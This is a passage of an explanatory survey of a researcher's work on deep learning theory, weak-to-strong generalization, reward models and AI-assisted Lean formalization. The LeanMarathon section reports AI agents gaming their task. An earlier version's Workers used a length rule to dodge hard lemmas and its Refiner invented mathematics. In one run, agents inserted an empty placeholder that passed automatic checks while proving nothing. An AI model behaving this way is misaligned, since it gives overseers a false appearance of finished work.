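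It's hard to say how much of this carries over to real networks. The theorems assume normally distributed inputs with independent coordinates, so the inputs alone contain no information about which directions matter. Images and text are highly structured, which could make the useful features easier to find, or different. Most of the networks have two layers, and the proofs often train the layers one at a time, whereas in practice they all change together. Lee, Nichani and others have since extended some of the theory to three layers. The results do prove that gradient descent can learn features and that doing so can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, which the kernel theory could not show.

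### Optimizers at the edge of stability

The theorems also tend to assume small step sizes, but practitioners use larger ones. On the loss ½Sx², whose curvature is S, gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS at each step. If S is greater than 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of real networks, meaning the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, typically rises to 2/η during training and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls in the long run. They called this state the edge of stability.

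Damian, Nichani and Lee explained in 2023 why training doesn't diverge. In a small example of the mechanism, the loss is ½sx², where the curvature s is also a parameter, and the step size is 0.1, so the threshold is 20. If s starts at 21, each step multiplies x by about −1.1. But each step also lowers s by 0.05x², whether x is positive or negative. If x starts near zero, it grows to about 1.4 in size before s falls below 20, and then the oscillation dies away. In a neural network, ordinary training tends to raise the sharpness again, so the cycle repeats.

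The exact oscillations are often chaotic, especially when the loss is too sharp in several directions at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, a paper Lee co-authored, modeled only their average path. For one unstable direction, the average weights follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness and σ² is the variance of the oscillation. The variance looks like an unknown, but only one value keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η, and the authors solve for it. The resulting path, which they call a central flow, follows the gradient with the part that would increase the sharpness removed. The loss along it never rises.

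They compared central flows with actual training on six kinds of network, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba, a newer sequence model. The image networks learned from part of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled pictures, and the others learned to sort sequences. In one run, a vision transformer with step size 0.01 reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900. After that, the central flow stayed close to the real weights, while the usual continuous model of gradient descent drifted away. The flow also predicted the size of the oscillations, though they look erratic.

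RMSProp, which is the popular optimizer Adam without its momentum term, divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. It had been unclear what the step size adapts to. In a simplified version with one step size for all the weights, Cohen and colleagues found that the effective step size averages 2/S, the largest stable step size at the current sharpness, S. If the steps are too large, oscillations increase the gradients, which raises the running average and shrinks the steps.

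The learning rate a user chooses therefore doesn't directly set the step size once training reaches the edge of stability. A higher rate produces larger oscillations, which push the weights toward flatter regions, where larger steps are stable. When Cohen and colleagues removed this push from the flow, training was faster at first but slower in the long run. In *Understanding Adaptive Optimizers with Central Flows*, Damian (2026) describes the strategy as taking the largest possible steps while avoiding regions that force smaller ones. Full RMSProp, with a separate step size for each weight, does something similar.

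Central flows are closer to practice than the feature learning theorems, but they have weaker mathematical support. Cohen and colleagues derived them informally and justified them with experiments. The experiments used small networks, because simulating a flow takes a lot of computation, and computed each gradient from all the training data, whereas practitioners use random batches. The predictions become less accurate at high learning rates. The theory also does not explain why sharpness rises in the first place.

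Newer models are meant to capture more detail. *Rod Flow* (2026) tracks gradient descent more closely than the central flow does on a loss with two variables. On a convolutional network, *Edge Flow* (2026) and the central flow both match the overall course of training, but the central flow holds the sharpness at 2/η, so it doesn't show how the sharpness first overshoots and then settles. Researchers are still working out how these models are related, most recently in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026).

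## Recent work on transformers, weak supervision and computer-checked mathematics

### How a transformer finds the token that matters

The feature learning theorems assume inputs with independent coordinates, but in text each word depends on particular earlier words. Transformers handle this with attention. At each position the network takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and training determines the weights. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that gradient descent can find which earlier position matters.

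In their task, each token in a sequence depends on at most one earlier token, called its parent. The network has to predict what would follow the last token, which is random. It isn't given the pattern of parents, but it can learn this over many sequences because the pattern is the same in all of them. Each sequence has its own random table of probabilities for a token given its parent, so the network has to estimate the table from that sequence alone. If every token's parent is the token before it, the solution is an induction head, which looks up what came after earlier occurrences of the current token. Researchers had already found this kind of circuit in language models.

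Nichani and his coauthors analyzed a two-layer transformer, keeping only the weights that had grown large when they trained the full version. They trained the first layer and then the second, using the exact average loss instead of a sample. Early in training, the gradient pushes each position to attend to another by an amount that depends on how their tokens are related. For a token's parent, the token it depends on, this amount equals a form of mutual information, which measures how much one token reveals about another. Information can only be lost along a chain of dependent tokens, so no other position gets a stronger push. For example, if there are two symbols and each token repeats its parent's symbol with probability 0.9, the push is 0.64 toward the parent and 0.51 toward the grandparent. Attention to the parent grows fastest until it takes up nearly all the weight. The second layer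 then learns to find the positions whose parent matches the last token, and averages the symbols there.

The loss approaches its minimum as sequences get longer, and the trained network also works on tables unlike those it trained on, as long as no transition is too rare. In experiments where all the weights could change, the first layer still converged to the hidden pattern of parents. When tokens had two or three parents, each attention head learned a different one. The proof doesn't cover that case, which would require showing how training assigns different parents to different heads.

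### Learning from a weaker teacher

People train language models partly by labeling examples and rating outputs. This becomes harder as models get better than people at a task, because the labels then contain mistakes the model could have avoided. A central question in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is whether people can still get good behavior from such a model. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed studying this with existing models, using a weak model in place of the human. The weak model learns from true labels and then labels new examples, and a stronger model learns from those. The stronger model often ends up more accurate than the weak one, which is known as weak-to-strong generalization.

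The student outperforms the teacher even on easy tasks that the teacher can represent well, so its advantage can't always come from representing a task that the teacher can't. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Lee, explains how the student can do better on these easy tasks.

They modeled fine-tuning as linear regression on features each model learned in earlier training. The features relevant to the task span t dimensions in the teacher and s in the student. The overlap between these two spaces, o, is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them, so a partly aligned direction counts as a fraction of a dimension. Both models can represent the task almost perfectly, and nearly all the error comes from random noise with variance σ² in the n true labels used to train the teacher.

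When the teacher fits those labels, it also fits some of the noise. With normally distributed features, fitting the noise adds σ²/(n − t − 1) to the teacher's expected squared error for each of its t dimensions. If each dimension adds one unit, a teacher with 100 dimensions has 100 units of variance.

The student then fits N examples that the teacher has labeled, and what it does with the teacher's error depends on the features involved:

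- Where the features overlap, the student can represent the teacher's error exactly. It copies the error in full, however many examples it gets.
- Elsewhere, the teacher's error has nothing to do with the student's features, so to the student it looks like fresh random noise on each example. A regression with s adjustable coefficients and N examples absorbs, on average, only a fraction s/N of such noise.

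The student's variance, in the same units, is therefore o + (s/N)(t − o). With a teacher dimension of 100, a student dimension of 50, an overlap of 20 and 1,000 weakly labeled examples, the student's variance is 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 24 units, compared with the teacher's 100. Ten times as many examples would reduce it only to 20.4, because the 20 units from the overlap remain. With no overlap, 1,000 examples would reduce it to 5.

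Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's brand from a photograph. The teacher might rely on the shape of the car and the student on the logo. If the teacher has learned something slightly wrong about shapes, its mistakes are nearly unrelated to the logos, and the student averages them away.

Even if the student beats the teacher, the procedure is worthwhile only if the student also does better than it would by learning from the true labels directly. Suppose there are 201 true labels, so that one unit is σ²/100. The student's variance is then 0.24σ² if it learns from the teacher and 50σ²/150, or about 0.33σ², if it learns from the true labels. If the overlap were 45 instead of 20, learning from the teacher would give a variance of 0.48σ², and the student would do better with the true labels.

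The experiments on artificial data closely matched these formulas. The teacher had 200 dimensions and the student 100. With an overlap of 10, the student outperformed both its teacher and a copy of itself trained on the true labels, given enough weakly labeled examples and a moderate number with true labels. With an overlap of 90, it still outperformed the teacher but not the copy. When the label noise was very small, it sometimes did not outperform the teacher either.

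Dong and colleagues also tested real models. In one experiment, five image networks each taught a stronger one, CLIP, to estimate people's ages from photographs. The researchers compared CLIP with its teacher and with a student trained on true labels, and measured how much of the gap between those two it closed. CLIP closed more of the gap when a smaller share of the teacher's features overlapped with its own. However, the teachers with less overlap also had more dimensions than CLIP, which should also help, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A test on colored handwritten digits is more convincing because the teachers all had between 117 and 128 dimensions. Those with an overlap of about 2 gave better results than those with 6 or 7. The pattern also appeared when small language models taught a larger one to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. In all three settings, adding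 noise to the labels increased the student's relative advantage, as one would expect if the benefit comes from averaging noise away.

The theory is much less informative about systematic errors. It bounds the student's systematic error by the teacher's plus whatever the student's features can't capture. The student's error is strictly lower in some cases, but Dong and colleagues don't establish by how much. This limits what the result implies about human supervision, since people often make the same mistake repeatedly. A student that can represent such a mistake may learn it, and more labels from the same people won't correct it.

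The theory also holds each model's features fixed, so the student can only reweight features it already has. Dong and colleagues justify this assumption with evidence that fine-tuning tends to stay in the kernel regime, where feature learning is limited. Their result therefore offers little insight into a student that learns new features from its teacher's labels.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

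Chatbot developers often train a language model to produce outputs that get higher scores from a reward model, which learns to score outputs from people's preferences. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues, including Lee, proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that training with an accurate reward model can still be extremely slow. Suppose the language model gives answers A and B equally often, and A is better. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them as accurately as one that scores them 1 and 0, but the resulting gradient is 100 times smaller. Multiplying all the scores doesn't solve this if most of the range of scores is taken up by outputs that the language model almost never writes. In general, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows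 at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the scores across the outputs that the language model initially tends to write. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. In place of human judgment, they used the scores of an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward. Five of the reward models ranked between 59% and 66% of the language model's own outputs correctly. The researchers made a sixth, with perfect accuracy, by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The variance of its rewards was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and the true reward rose much more slowly in training with it than with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training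 prompts), one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. Accuracy still matters in longer training, when a language model can learn to exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes. The best reward model also depended on the language model, so a single ranking of reward models can be misleading.

### Computer-checked learning theory

Lee's 2026 papers on computer-checked mathematics deal with proofs in machine learning theory, his own field. These proofs have become long enough that reviewers struggle to verify every step. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write proofs as code and the computer checks each step. They can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean reports every gap. Lean's large shared library, Mathlib, lacked much of what learning theory needs.

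In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) produced about 30,000 lines of Lean, with no gaps in the proofs, covering standard tools for bounding a model's error on new data. One is the result that a function of many independent normal variables rarely strays far from its average, as long as it doesn't change too steeply. Another, Dudley's entropy integral, bounds the expected maximum of a random process by counting how many small balls it takes to cover the set on which the process is defined. They then used these tools to prove error bounds for linear regression and for a close relative of the lasso, the subject of Lee's early work.

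They describe the library as built from scratch. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), from a related project, adds that the starting material included a little existing Lean code, but still describes the library as an independent development.

The work took about 500 hours of supervised use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.5. People chose the proof strategies and divided the theorems into lemmas, and the agent wrote the Lean code. It proved about 15% of the results alone and another 30% from a sketch. For about 40%, a person first had to write out the full proof in ordinary language, and the last 15% required closer intervention. The agent failed about 70% of the time when given loose instructions. A structured task file with the exact statement, the relevant lemmas and a detailed plan reduced first-attempt failures to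 about 15%.

Repeating a failed attempt with the same instructions almost never helped. One result took four versions of the plan. The first used a standard theorem about limits that applies only to nonnegative functions, but the function here, t log t, is negative between 0 and 1. The agent succeeded once the plan included instructions for shifting the function.

A bigger danger is a mistake in the statement being proved. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as coded, but it does not check that the code matches what the mathematician meant. Zhang and colleagues found three false statements that had survived several rounds of the agent's own review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people review every target statement before an agent tries to prove it, and check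 it again if the agent repeatedly fails.

### LeanMarathon

The next project automated much of this supervision. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that translates whole research papers into Lean. Lee and Zhang wrote it with Liu, Taiji Suzuki and Yuekai Sun, who had worked with Lee on the lasso more than a decade earlier.

The system keeps everything in one file, the blueprint, which lists the lemmas with their Lean statements, explanations in ordinary mathematical language and the links between them. A Blueprinter agent drafts it from the paper, and a Target-Reviewer checks that the main theorems are stated correctly. Workers then prove the lemmas in parallel, starting with those that don't depend on unproved results. A Worker can't alter the statement it is trying to prove. If it finds the statement is wrong, it reports this to a Refiner, which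 compares the blueprint with the paper and makes repairs. An automatic check rejects changes that break the file or leave a lemma that no later result uses, since an unused lemma is a sign that the agents have strayed from their task.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two recent papers about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One proves that certain sums over rapidly growing sequences are irrational, and the other mostly concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. AI had helped find the results in both. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and received only the papers and the statements to prove. They proved all seven target theorems in three runs without human help. In all, they proved 258 lemmas and theorems, and the computing cost about $1,070 at list prices. Aristotle, a commercial agent, finished neither paper in runs of 40 and 24 hours. Others had already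 translated two of the seven theorems into Lean, but LeanMarathon's agents had no access to the web.

The agents found a gap in the first paper's proof. One step assumes that every term in a stretch of the sequence is at least eⁿ, but the conditions don't guarantee this for the term at the chosen peak. A Worker noticed the problem, and the Refiner fixed it by changing a supporting lemma, so the theorem still holds. Other problems came from Lean's conventions. Lean gives a divergent sum of real numbers the value 0, so one target bound held even for a divergent series until the agents added the condition that the series converge.

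Much of the translation was filling in steps missing from the papers. One proof of about 62 lines in the second paper became roughly 84 definitions and lemmas. A step described there as "a routine calculation" took about 14 lemmas.

The system's design mattered a great deal. An earlier version worked on the first paper for about twelve days and proved none of the target theorems. Its Refiner had no access to the original paper, so it invented mathematics that wasn't in it and led the proof further astray. Its Workers could abandon any lemma whose proof would exceed a certain length, and they used this rule to avoid hard problems. The later version gave the Refiner the paper and removed the length rule.

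It failed on another proof, OpenAI's 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof relies on advanced number theory that was almost entirely missing from Mathlib. The agents replaced it with an empty placeholder, and the work stalled when later steps needed the missing objects. The file had passed the automatic checks even though it proved nothing meaningful, so someone still has to read the definitions.

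These papers also contain the clearest statements Lee has co-written about AI as a mathematical assistant. *LeanMarathon* calls machine-checked proof the strongest available guarantee that an AI-discovered proof is correct, and a prerequisite for relying on AI in mathematics at scale. It also describes possible textbooks that present the same checked proof at several levels of detail, from a short overview to a full derivation. *AI4SLT* recommends formalization as training for students because it forces them to understand every assumption. These are joint positions, and no post, talk or interview turned up in which Lee discusses the subject on his own, nor did any public statement by him on AI risk or governance.
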